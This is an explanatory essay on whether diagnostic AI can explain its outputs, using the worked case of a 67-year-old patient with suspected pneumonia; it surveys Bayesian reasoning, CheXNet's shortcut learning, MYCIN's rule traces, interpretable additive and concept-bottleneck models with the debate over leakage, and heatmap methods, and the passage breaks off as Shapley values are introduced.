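# Can AI explain its medical diagnoses, and what would general AI change?

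## What it means to explain a diagnosis

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, and returns a disease or the probability of one. Radiologists already use it to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding inside the skull. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even when they can see the code and every number in it. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the missing reasons. They disagree about what counts as a good reason, and some critics doubt that medicine should require one.

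A hypothetical 67-year-old patient has a fever, a cough, breathlessness and a shadow on the chest X-ray. The patient may have pneumonia, an infection of the lung. Heart failure, in which fluid backs up into the lungs, or a clot in the lung could look much the same. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings. The ranking matters here because these diseases need different treatments. Antibiotics, for example, don't treat a clot.

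### A diagnosis with its reasons showing

Suppose that one in five patients who arrive in this state has pneumonia. That 20% is the prior, the probability before the doctor weighs any further finding. The doctor then listens to the chest and hears crackles over the shadow. Suppose that such crackles turn up in 50% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of those without it. Dividing one figure by the other gives 5, the likelihood ratio of the finding. By Bayes' rule, the doctor multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

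- prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after the finding: 0.25 × 5 = 1.25
- probability: 1.25 / (1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.56

So the probability of pneumonia has risen from 20% to about 56%. The same figures also give a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some fact had been different. Without the crackles, the ratio would have been 50% over 90%, and the probability would have fallen to about 12%. A colleague who disagrees can identify which figure they dispute. The initial 20% may be too high for this hospital in July, or crackles may be more common in heart failure than the 10% figure implies.

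This view of diagnosis owes most to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), which set out for doctors how logic, probability and the value of outcomes enter their reasoning. Forty years later, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* (Fieschi and Gouvernet) described the procedure as listing the diseases that fit the findings, using Bayes' rule to put a probability on each, and then choosing the action with the best expected result. Textbooks report how often a disease produces a finding, and that rate is fairly stable. But the prior probability of each disease varies with place, season and the kind of patient a practice attracts, so each practice has to estimate its own.

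The model is too simple for real wards. As Fieschi and Gouvernet point out, it treats every symptom as present or absent and works best when the patient has only one illness. But a 67-year-old may well have pneumonia that has caused a weak heart to fail. Multiplying several likelihood ratios also assumes that the findings are independent once the disease is known, and fever and cough are not. Still, unlike in most modern systems, the reasons the calculation displays are the quantities that produce the answer, and each has a medical meaning.

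### What an image classifier computes

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a 121-layer neural network trained to detect pneumonia on frontal chest X-rays. It is old by AI standards, but its design is public and simple to describe.

The software first shrinks the film to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves a grid of 50,176 brightness values. The rest is arithmetic on that grid. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains it for radiologists. A typical layer slides a small filter, often three numbers by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each filter number by the value underneath and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The layer sets negative values to zero, other steps shrink the grid, and the next layer applies its own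 filters to the result. Early filters respond to edges and later ones to complicated combinations of them. At the end, the network reduces each of the last grids to one number, takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability.

Nobody writes the filters by hand. They start from values that an earlier training run on everyday photographs has produced, and training on chest films then adjusts them. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 98,637 films for this. A film counted as positive if text-reading software had picked out pneumonia in the radiologist's report. For each film the training program computes a penalty, or loss. Leaving aside a weighting that compensates for the rarity of pneumonia, the loss on a positive film is −log *p*, where *p* is the network's probability of pneumonia. An output of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 costs 2.3. The program then nudges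 every adjustable number *w* in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

*w* ← *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here α is a small step size. Repeating this update thousands of times produces the finished network. Nothing in the formula refers to lungs or bacteria, so training reinforces any pattern that correlates with the label.

On 420 test films, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its positive findings that were correct with the share of actual cases it found. Four radiologists averaged 0.387. Neither the network nor the radiologists had the patients' histories, so the comparison is narrow.

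The network's last step resembles the Bayes calculation. In logarithmic form, Bayes' rule adds the log of the prior odds to the log of each likelihood ratio. The network's final layer also computes log odds as a sum, with 1,024 terms in a standard network of this type. But each of those terms is the product of more than a hundred layers of filtering, and none has a name, as "crackles" does in the doctor's sum. If the network also gave 56% for the 67-year-old's film, no one could find how much of that came from the shadow. The fever would have contributed nothing, because the network never received it.

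*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) observes that a full map of a network's weights, from input to output, would be a complete explanation but useless in nearly all cases. A network with the CheXNet design has 6,963,081 weights, according to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018).

### When the explanation and the justification part

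An explanation here is an account of why the system produced this output for this patient. A justification gives medical reasons why the conclusion is right, whether or not the system relied on them. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction for algorithmic decisions in general, in which explanations describe how a decision came about and justifications aim to make it acceptable. Philosophers have long made a similar distinction about human conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that guided the person who did it.

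In the Bayes calculation, the explanation of a diagnosis is also its justification, but in a trained network the two can differ, as Zech and colleagues found. They trained a network of the CheXNet design on films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new films from the same two places, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random film with the disease above a random film without it; guessing gives 0.5.) On films from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled films. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image, and did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH films, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner.

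To test this, the team built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

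A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease, is a shortcut. Knowing the hospital still has some value. Ledley and Lusted accounted for it in the prior probability, where a doctor can see it and replace it when the patient is at a different hospital. The network mixes it with information from the lungs, and nobody can then remove it.

Suppose this happened with the 67-year-old. The diagnosis may be right, and fever, cough and a shadow in the expected place may justify it, but the explanation for why the network gave it would be a metal marker. Zech and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they have not shown, that a network could treat the look of films from a portable scanner as a sign of pneumonia, since these films often come from patients too sick to go to the radiology department.

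Later work on other films supports the same conclusion. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out parts of chest films from PadChest, a large public collection. For all five conditions they studied, networks trained on whole films did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Some of this is expected, because an enlarged heart lies between the lungs and fluid can collect around them. But pneumonia is in the lungs, and the networks did little or no better than chance at detecting it when only the lungs were visible.

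### Faithful, plausible, built in or added later

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Gorkem Durak, Ulas Bagci and colleagues, stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. If a metal marker in the image raised the model's score, an explanation citing the marker would be faithful but would seem absurd to any doctor. A heatmap, an image overlay marking the regions said to have influenced the model, could instead highlight the shadow on the patient's scan. That explanation would be plausible but false, and it would be more dangerous because a doctor looking at it couldn't tell it from a true one.

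How much to worry about whether an explanation is faithful depends partly on where it comes from. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes systems that are interpretable by design from those that need an explanation afterwards. In an interpretable system, such as a short decision tree or the Bayes calculation, the reasons shown are the steps that compute the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step, applied to a model that wasn't designed to be understood, so whether it reflects how the model computed its output is an open question each time. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) notes the complaint that post-hoc methods merely rationalise the output.

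Holzinger and colleagues remark that human experts often cannot explain their own decisions. This weakens the case for holding software to a standard that clinicians often don't meet, but it doesn't make a misleading heatmap any safer.

### Who is asking

Ploug and Holm argue that what counts as a good explanation depends on what the asker is puzzled about. "Probably because you have 60 pack-years of smoking" is a proper answer to a patient who asks why they have lung cancer, although a cell biologist could give a more detailed one. One system may therefore need to answer several different questions.

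The clinician treating the 67-year-old has to decide tonight whether to start antibiotics and whether to order a scan for a clot. An explanation helps by showing which findings drove the score, whether they make medical sense, and how reliable the model is for a patient like this. Holzinger and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to what one physician tells another in a report, rather than to a lesson for students or a scientific theory.

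Patients more often ask about the conclusion. Ploug and Holm list likely questions, such as how good the AI is, who made it, and whether the doctor followed its advice and why. They attribute these questions to surprise, suspicion or a wish for certainty. A surprised patient wants to know why the diagnosis is pneumonia and not, say, the heart failure a neighbour had. Doctors can answer that fairly naturally, because they diagnose by comparing rival explanations of the same findings. CheXNet doesn't make that comparison. Its extended version gives separate probabilities for 14 abnormalities, which include an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs but not a clot. A suspicious patient may want a second opinion more than an explanation.

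Developers look for faults across thousands of cases, and an implausible explanation can be the most useful kind for them because it may reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. They can also run experiments with *RoentMod*, an image-editing model from 2026 that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray, to see how a classifier's scores change. In existing classifiers, adding one disease also raised the scores for others. This is a serious fault when a patient's differential diagnosis includes both pneumonia and heart failure.

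A regulator judging a product needs to know what it is for, which patients supplied the training data, how it performs in different groups and where it fails. The law mostly requires this kind of information, and seldom requires the reasons behind a single result.

### Narrow and general, weak and strong

CheXNet is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task. General AI would handle most kinds of intellectual task. The difference is one of degree, and a large language model is much more general than CheXNet. It is trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in words, and it can often answer questions about images too. It can take in the 67-year-old's history along with the film and write a paragraph of reasons.

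The terms weak and strong AI come from the philosopher John Searle, who doubted that running a program could ever amount to understanding. Weak AI is a useful tool for studying the mind, while strong AI is a machine that really has a mind and understands.

People often confuse the two pairs, and many writers use "strong AI" to mean general AI. But a system could handle nearly every task in a hospital without understanding anything, so progress towards generality does not settle whether a system has a mind.

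### Four views

What to do about diagnostic systems that give no checkable reasons is a matter on which people hold roughly four positions:

- Build the reasons into the system, so that what the doctor reads is how the answer came about.
- Keep the best-performing black box and explain it afterwards, with heatmaps, feature scores or similar tools.
- Let a general model explain itself in words, as a colleague would, and answer follow-up questions.
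- Test the system thoroughly on real patients and do not ask it for reasons. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If heatmaps and written reasons are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, then explaining afterwards has few drawbacks and the case for rebuilding systems from scratch is much weaker. If they are merely plausible, they may do harm. Even a faithful explanation is of limited use unless it helps clinicians catch the model's errors, which has to be tested in experiments with clinicians. More general AI might make explanation easier, because it can converse, or harder, because it has far more internal processing to explain. Whether a machine that can explain its diagnosis has thereby taken a step from weak AI towards strong AI is partly a philosophical question.

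## The case for building the reasons into the system

One way to guarantee that an explanation is faithful is to use the computation itself as the explanation, as in the Bayes calculation. Some of the best-known early medical AI systems worked this way. Their builders soon found that a doctor can read the computation and still not find a reason for the conclusion.

### MYCIN and its rules

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Experts supplied its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce Rule 009 in *Methods for Generating Explanations*: if a bacterium is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a value of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

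The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the expert would believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. If the conditions had a certainty of only 0.9, MYCIN multiplied the two numbers and gave *Neisseria* 0.72. If another rule then supported *Neisseria* with 0.5, the program removed half of the remaining doubt, which raised the certainty to 0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86.

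Suppose the 67-year-old's infection has spread to the blood, and the laboratory has grown a rod-shaped, Gram-negative bacterium from it. MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, the program prints the rule it is working on and separates the conditions it has already established (Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives a certainty factor of 0.8 to the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows that it is trying to find the family in order to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see how a condition was established. For the oxygen condition, the program shows the earlier rule that established it, and for the Gram stain,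 it shows that the doctor typed in the result.

These explanations required only a simple mechanism. During a consultation, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and, when a rule didn't apply, which condition had failed. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it. The explanations were faithful almost by definition, because the printed text was a translation of the rules the program had run.

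### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, ran into the limits of this when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. A student who asks why can only get the rule back. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN worked well without that fact, so nobody had put it in. But a doctor who knows it can judge when to break the rule, for instance if nothing else will treat a dangerous infection.

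So a trace of the rules explains what the system did without justifying it. Clancey also found that the trace could mislead. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism, only to avoid asking about alcoholism in children, but in the trace the age looks like medical evidence. MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them, so it often considered one disease before another only because someone had entered that rule first. The certainty factors could mislead too, because in some rules they combined how likely an organism was with how important it was to cover it when choosing a drug.

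Physicians often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey's partial remedy was a program that restated the conditions of 40 meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, it printed that drinkers may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets bacteria into the lungs. Clancey did not want to rebuild the diagnostic rules around such steps, because doctors can seldom observe them and mostly infer them from the diagnosis. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) described these justifications as post-hoc design rationales, which help people see why someone wrote a rule but don't prove the rule correct.

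In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) tried a more thorough fix. The program advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that the 67-year-old might receive if the diagnosis were heart failure. An older version could print that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high. It couldn't print the medical reason for reducing the dose, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

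Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore stored medical facts separately from general principles of treatment, and an automatic programmer used both to write the dosing program. XPLAIN kept a record of how each general goal had turned into particular lines of code. When a user asked for a justification, it could look up the fact and the principle behind the current step. Of the early systems, XPLAIN probably came closest to joining explanation and justification. Someone had to write down the medical knowledge in advance, in a form a computer could use, and this was done for major portions of a program that advised on one group of drugs.

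INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was built to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. It scored diseases with hand-set numbers, such as how strongly a finding suggests a disease and how often the disease produces the finding. Its builders, Miller, Pople and Myers, tested it on 19 difficult published cases and reported the results in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982). They judged the program too unreliable for clinical use. Although every number in it had a medical meaning, they listed its inability to explain its reasoning among its faults.

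### Rudin's argument

Models trained on data later overtook handwritten rules. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis, 2023) gives the usual account, in which the newer models were more effective but more opaque, so accuracy and interpretability seemed to conflict. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that this conflict is inevitable. Rudin's 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to build models that people can read in the first place.

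Part of the argument is logical. If a simple model built to explain a black box matched it on every patient, the hospital could use the simple model instead. If it doesn't match, it misdescribes the black box for some patients. With 90% agreement, that is one patient in ten, and the doctor has no way to tell whether the 67-year-old is among them.

Rudin argues that black boxes often aren't much more accurate than models people can read, at least for data in which each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin reasons that when data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well, and if that set is large, it probably includes one that people can read. Rudin doesn't prove that such a model exists for every problem, and concedes that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. But people who can read a model also notice when it has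 learned something absurd, and they can fix the data and train again. Comparing two finished models on a fixed dataset leaves out that benefit.

Rudin proposes a narrower policy than her paper's title suggests, which is that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. Companies that sell black boxes have little reason to look for an interpretable model, since they profit from keeping the formula secret and mostly don't suffer the consequences of a wrong decision about a patient.

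The constraint that makes a model interpretable depends on the problem. It might be to use only a handful of variables, or never to lower the predicted risk as a dangerous finding gets worse. This makes the case for interpretable models fairly strong for tables of clinical data. The right constraint is less obvious for a chest X-ray, where no single pixel means anything by itself.

### Additive models and the asthma patients

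An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a starting value and each *f* is a curve fitted to one variable, such as age. The Bayes calculation in logarithmic form is a special case. A version called GA²M also allows terms for pairs of variables, which a doctor can view as a coloured grid. Prentzas and colleagues list it among the models that offer both high performance and interpretability.

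*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied GA²M to 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The model predicted their risk of death, not their diagnosis, and was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed and who could safely go home. One of its terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The pattern was in the data because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send them home would remove the care that had kept them alive. In the 1990s, an earlier project on the same data had found the same pattern with a rule-learning program. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. They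 could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

The repair is simple with an additive model. Suppose the 67-year-old has asthma, the asthma term is −0.7, and all the other terms add up to −2.2. The total is −2.9, which corresponds to a predicted risk of death of about 5%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the predicted risk rises to about 10%, a difference that could affect whether the patient is sent home.

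GA²M was no less accurate on this task than a random forest, a standard black box that averages many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.846 for the random forest. Rudin has this sort of result in mind.

However, the edit removes a harmful number without supplying the right one, because the data include almost no asthma patients who went without the extra care. To estimate how asthma patients would have fared without that care, a model would need to represent causes, as counterfactual approaches to diagnosis try to do. Someone also has to notice the error. Any doctor will be suspicious of a curve that makes asthma look protective, but a wrong term for an obscure blood test may look reasonable.

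### From the image to named findings

A concept bottleneck is an attempt to build something like an additive model for images. One network turns the image into scores for named findings, or concepts. A second, usually much simpler model computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses melanoma as an example. The system first estimates whether a skin lesion has streaks or dots, which dermatologists already look for. A clinician can then check whether the streaks are really there, and whether they change the probability of melanoma in a sensible direction.

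For the 67-year-old, the named findings might be consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus) and an enlarged heart. Suppose that the second model computes the log odds of pneumonia as

−1.5 + 3 × consolidation − 1 × enlarged heart

and that the network scores consolidation at 0.3 and the enlarged heart at 0.8. The total is −1.4, or a probability of about 20%. The doctor looks at the film, sees obvious consolidation and changes that score to 1. The total rises to 0.7 and the probability to about 67%. CheXNet offers nothing comparable. A doctor who disagrees with its output can ignore it, but can't tell it which part it got wrong.

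*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the design on grading the severity of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The bottleneck consisted of ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model's typical error was 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. When the researchers replaced the model's scores for just two findings with radiologists' readings, the error fell to about 0.3.

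Knee grading is a favourable case because radiologists assign the grade by looking at spurs and joint space. A list of such findings therefore contains nearly everything the second model needs. Koh and colleagues also tried bird photographs, where the listed features correspond less closely to the species. There the bottleneck raised the error rate from 17.5% to 19.9% or more, depending on how they trained it.

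Most of this research still uses bird photographs, because few datasets come with labelled concepts. Labelling 20 findings on every image costs roughly 20 times as much as labelling one. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the same collection of bird photographs. Six used the knee X-rays, which lack some of the concept labels, and seven used a large set of chest films whose labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Results from bird photographs show something about how the mathematics behaves, but little about whether a radiologist's list of findings is complete enough to diagnose from.

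### Comparison with earlier cases

Radiologists also reason by resemblance, and prototype networks try to copy this. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, a team that included Rudin, built one for breast masses in *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (2021). It works in stages:

1. A convolutional network turns each small region of the mammogram into a list of numbers.
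2. The system compares these lists with stored ones, called prototypes, which come from regions of training images. The closer two lists are, the higher the similarity score.
3. A weighted sum of the similarity scores says what kind of edge the mass has: smooth, blurred or spiculated, which means that it has spikes radiating outwards.
4. A last weighted sum turns the edge scores into a score for cancer. Spiculated edges raise it.

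The radiologist can see which earlier case the system matched, which region it matched and how many points the match contributed. To keep the network from matching on irrelevant tissue, radiologists outlined the important regions on a small number of training images, and training penalised the network for finding similarity elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues found that the network classified the edges no less accurately than a black box trained on the same data. A related design for reading EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, has since entered a trial with clinicians.

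The weak spot is the comparison. The system measures how close two lists of numbers are, and an ordinary convolutional network produces those numbers. Two regions may look alike to a radiologist because of their spikes, while the network may match them because of their brightness. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that image compression artefacts, which people hardly notice, were enough to change the similarity scores in a prototype network for photographs.

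### The cost in accuracy

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) trained three kinds of network on 764 lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. They trained each kind with and without a bottleneck of six findings that radiologists had rated, such as spiculation and texture, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Two of these, the vision transformer and Mamba, are newer designs than CheXNet's convolutional type and process an image as a series of patches. The figures are AUCs.

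| Network | No bottleneck | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 0.908 | 0.845 |
| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Mamba | 0.869 | 0.843 |

The loss in performance ranges from negligible to serious, depending on the network. A hospital would presumably compare the best network of each kind, where the drop from 0.908 to 0.873 is a real loss. Rudin's view could still be right, since the comparison covered only one bottleneck design and six findings, but these numbers don't show that image models can be made interpretable without reducing performance. A limitation of the whole table is that nodules were labeled cancerous if radiologists had rated them as probably so, without using biopsies.

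Defenders of bottlenecks can reply that the comparison is unfair because the design is meant to let doctors correct it. Parveen and Zia also tested this on their modified Mamba model by replacing its scores with radiologists' ratings. The AUC rose from about 0.84 to 0.893 with five findings corrected, then fell to 0.890 with all six. Even with a radiologist supplying every finding, the model did not match the unaided convolutional network. Only 7 of 15 training runs had no correction that worsened performance. In one part of the data, the model's own scores worked better than the radiologists' ratings (0.876 against 0.856). Parveen and Zia could not establish why, but leakage is one of the two explanations they consider.

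### Leakage

A consolidation score is meant to carry information about consolidation, but the network can use the decimals of a score such as 0.31 to encode something else. If training rewards accurate diagnoses, the network may learn to output 0.31 for films from one hospital and 0.34 for films from another, and the second model may learn to use the difference. The doctor sees a consolidation score of about 0.3 either way. Researchers call this leakage. In information theory, a concept leaks if its score holds more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does.

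High accuracy doesn't show that a model's concepts are meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) fitted bottlenecks to trained image networks, using random mixtures of each network's internal numbers as the "concepts". These concepts meant nothing, yet the models reached competitive accuracy. Given enough different mixtures, the final classifier can work out the original numbers, much like solving simultaneous equations, and diagnose from those. Putting medical names on the mixtures would have given a plausible but false explanation.

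Most researchers in the field therefore treat leakage as a defect. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) argue that a bottleneck's explanation is faithful only if the system detects each concept accurately and the concept's score contains no other information. They measured leakage in a model that sorted news articles and found that the concepts it detected badly also leaked the most. The model still sorted 98.1% of articles correctly, close to the 98.5% of a comparable black box, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. To remedy this, they add a penalty for leakage during training.

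*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this attitude is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that sticks to the list must do worse if a needed finding is missing. In a test with bird photographs and only 22 concepts, a leak-free model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unnamed channels identified 73.3% and detected the named concepts about equally well. Of the five concepts each model weighted most heavily for a given species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two leak-free models share when they start from different random values.

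Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part of the model holds the information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept is in the part that a user changes when correcting it. Training can encourage this with an extra penalty for wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their true values. A partial explanation from an accurate model then seems better than one from an inaccurate model.

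This argument is partly persuasive, but the bird result also counts against it. The gain of almost 26 percentage points came from information without a name, so for many birds the concepts shown can't have been the whole reason for the answer, and a user can't tell which birds those are. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaks carry shortcuts, saying that all neural networks have that problem. That's true, but avoiding it is a large part of why a hospital would want a bottleneck. If the hospital's metal marker can still affect the diagnosis through a side channel, a doctor who checks every named finding will miss its influence.

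Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in October 2026 with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions for being benign. The harm arises because the final model learns to use the named and unnamed parts together. Suppose a network tends to miss consolidation on films from portable scanners, and the final model has learned to compensate by raising its output whenever an unnamed channel signals a portable film. When the doctor corrects the consolidation score, the model still compensates, so its output is too high.

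Doctors will mostly correct only one or two findings, so Verghese and colleagues tested what happens when only some of a model's concepts have been corrected. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. The typical harm was small. A further penalty for any single correction that made the model worse cut that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

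Both sides now seem to agree that leakage can be harmless but that nobody should assume it is. For a diagnostic system, the practical test would be whether a clinician's first few corrections improve the answer. Researchers have so far run this test mainly on systems that identify birds.

### How the network found the finding

Even a concept bottleneck without leakage doesn't explain how it scores each concept. The doctor can see that a spiculation score of 0.7 raised the probability of cancer, and by how much, but not why the network gave that score, because the network is as opaque as CheXNet.

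Parveen and Zia's modified Mamba model divides a scan into 64 patches and excludes about two thirds of them. They proved that once the model has chosen which patches to exclude, nothing in them can affect the findings or the diagnosis. This is a stronger guarantee than a heatmap offers. But when they trained a copy of the model on shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing about spiculation or cancer, it kept almost exactly the same patches. The selection mostly reflected where the nodule was, which the researchers had shown the model by supplying outlines for half of the training patients. It gave no stable indication of what made one nodule spiculated and another lobed.

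A radiologist who thinks that 0.7 is wrong can overrule it, which most black boxes don't allow. But to find out whether the network was responding to spikes at the edge of the nodule or to something about the scanner, the radiologist has to use the same methods that people use to explain any other trained network.

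## The case for explaining a trained model afterwards

Many researchers would train whichever model is most accurate and leave it as it is. They would then study the whole diagnosis with separate tools to work out what the model responds to.

One reason to explain a model after training is accuracy. On the lung nodules, the best network without a bottleneck outperformed the best one with a bottleneck. A hospital that explains the first network afterwards keeps that advantage, because the explanation tools don't alter its weights. These tools also work on models that no hospital could afford to rebuild. And a network without a bottleneck may have learned a sign of disease that nobody has described, which a bottleneck's list of findings would leave out.

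Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations applies most to explanations that are simplified copies of the model. Many post-hoc methods report something narrower, such as how much the model's output falls when fever is removed from the input. Such a report can be exactly right even if nobody understands the model, although it may not tell the doctor what they needed to know.

*A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs from methods that use its internals. Shapley values need only the inputs and outputs, while most heatmaps for neural networks need the internals.

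### Heatmaps

Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight. With the weights fixed, the same calculus gives the rate at which the pneumonia score *y* changes with the brightness of one pixel *xᵢ*, written ∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*. If this gradient is 0.02, brightening the pixel by a small amount raises the score by about 0.02 times that amount. Colouring every pixel by the size of its gradient produces the simplest heatmap. This map is often speckled, and it shows only how the score responds to tiny changes in this film. A pixel can have a large gradient without having contributed much to the score.

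Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, gives smoother maps by working with the last grids of a convolutional network. A standard network of the CheXNet design has 1,024 of these, each with 7 × 7 cells. The method takes three steps:

1. For each grid *A*ᵏ, average the gradient of the score over the 49 cells to get the grid's weight: αₖ = (1/49) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ
2. For each cell, multiply every grid's value by its weight, add up the products and set negative totals to zero: *H*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ)
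3. Stretch the 7 × 7 map *H* to the size of the film and colour it.

Suppose there were only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. In the cell over the 67-year-old's shadow, their values are 2 and 1, so the weighted total is 0.7 and the cell lights up. In a corner cell, the values are 0.2 and 1.5, so the total is −0.35, which becomes zero.

Zech and colleagues used a forerunner of Grad-CAM that takes the weights directly from the network's final layer. In a network that averages each grid and then takes a weighted sum, the two methods give the same map, except for its scale and the negative cells. The cells then add up to the score, apart from a constant, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score. But earlier layers have mixed information from a wide area into each cell, so a bright cell over the shadow may partly reflect something beside the shadow.

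A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) says that the highlighted regions are hard to translate into meaningful concepts. A bright patch over the lower lung could reflect pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an odd-looking rib.

### Shapley values

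To see how much findings such as fever contributed to a prediction, a doctor would rather have a number for each one than a map. Shapley values provide these numbers. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members, and in a diagnostic model they divide the rise in predicted risk among the patient's findings.

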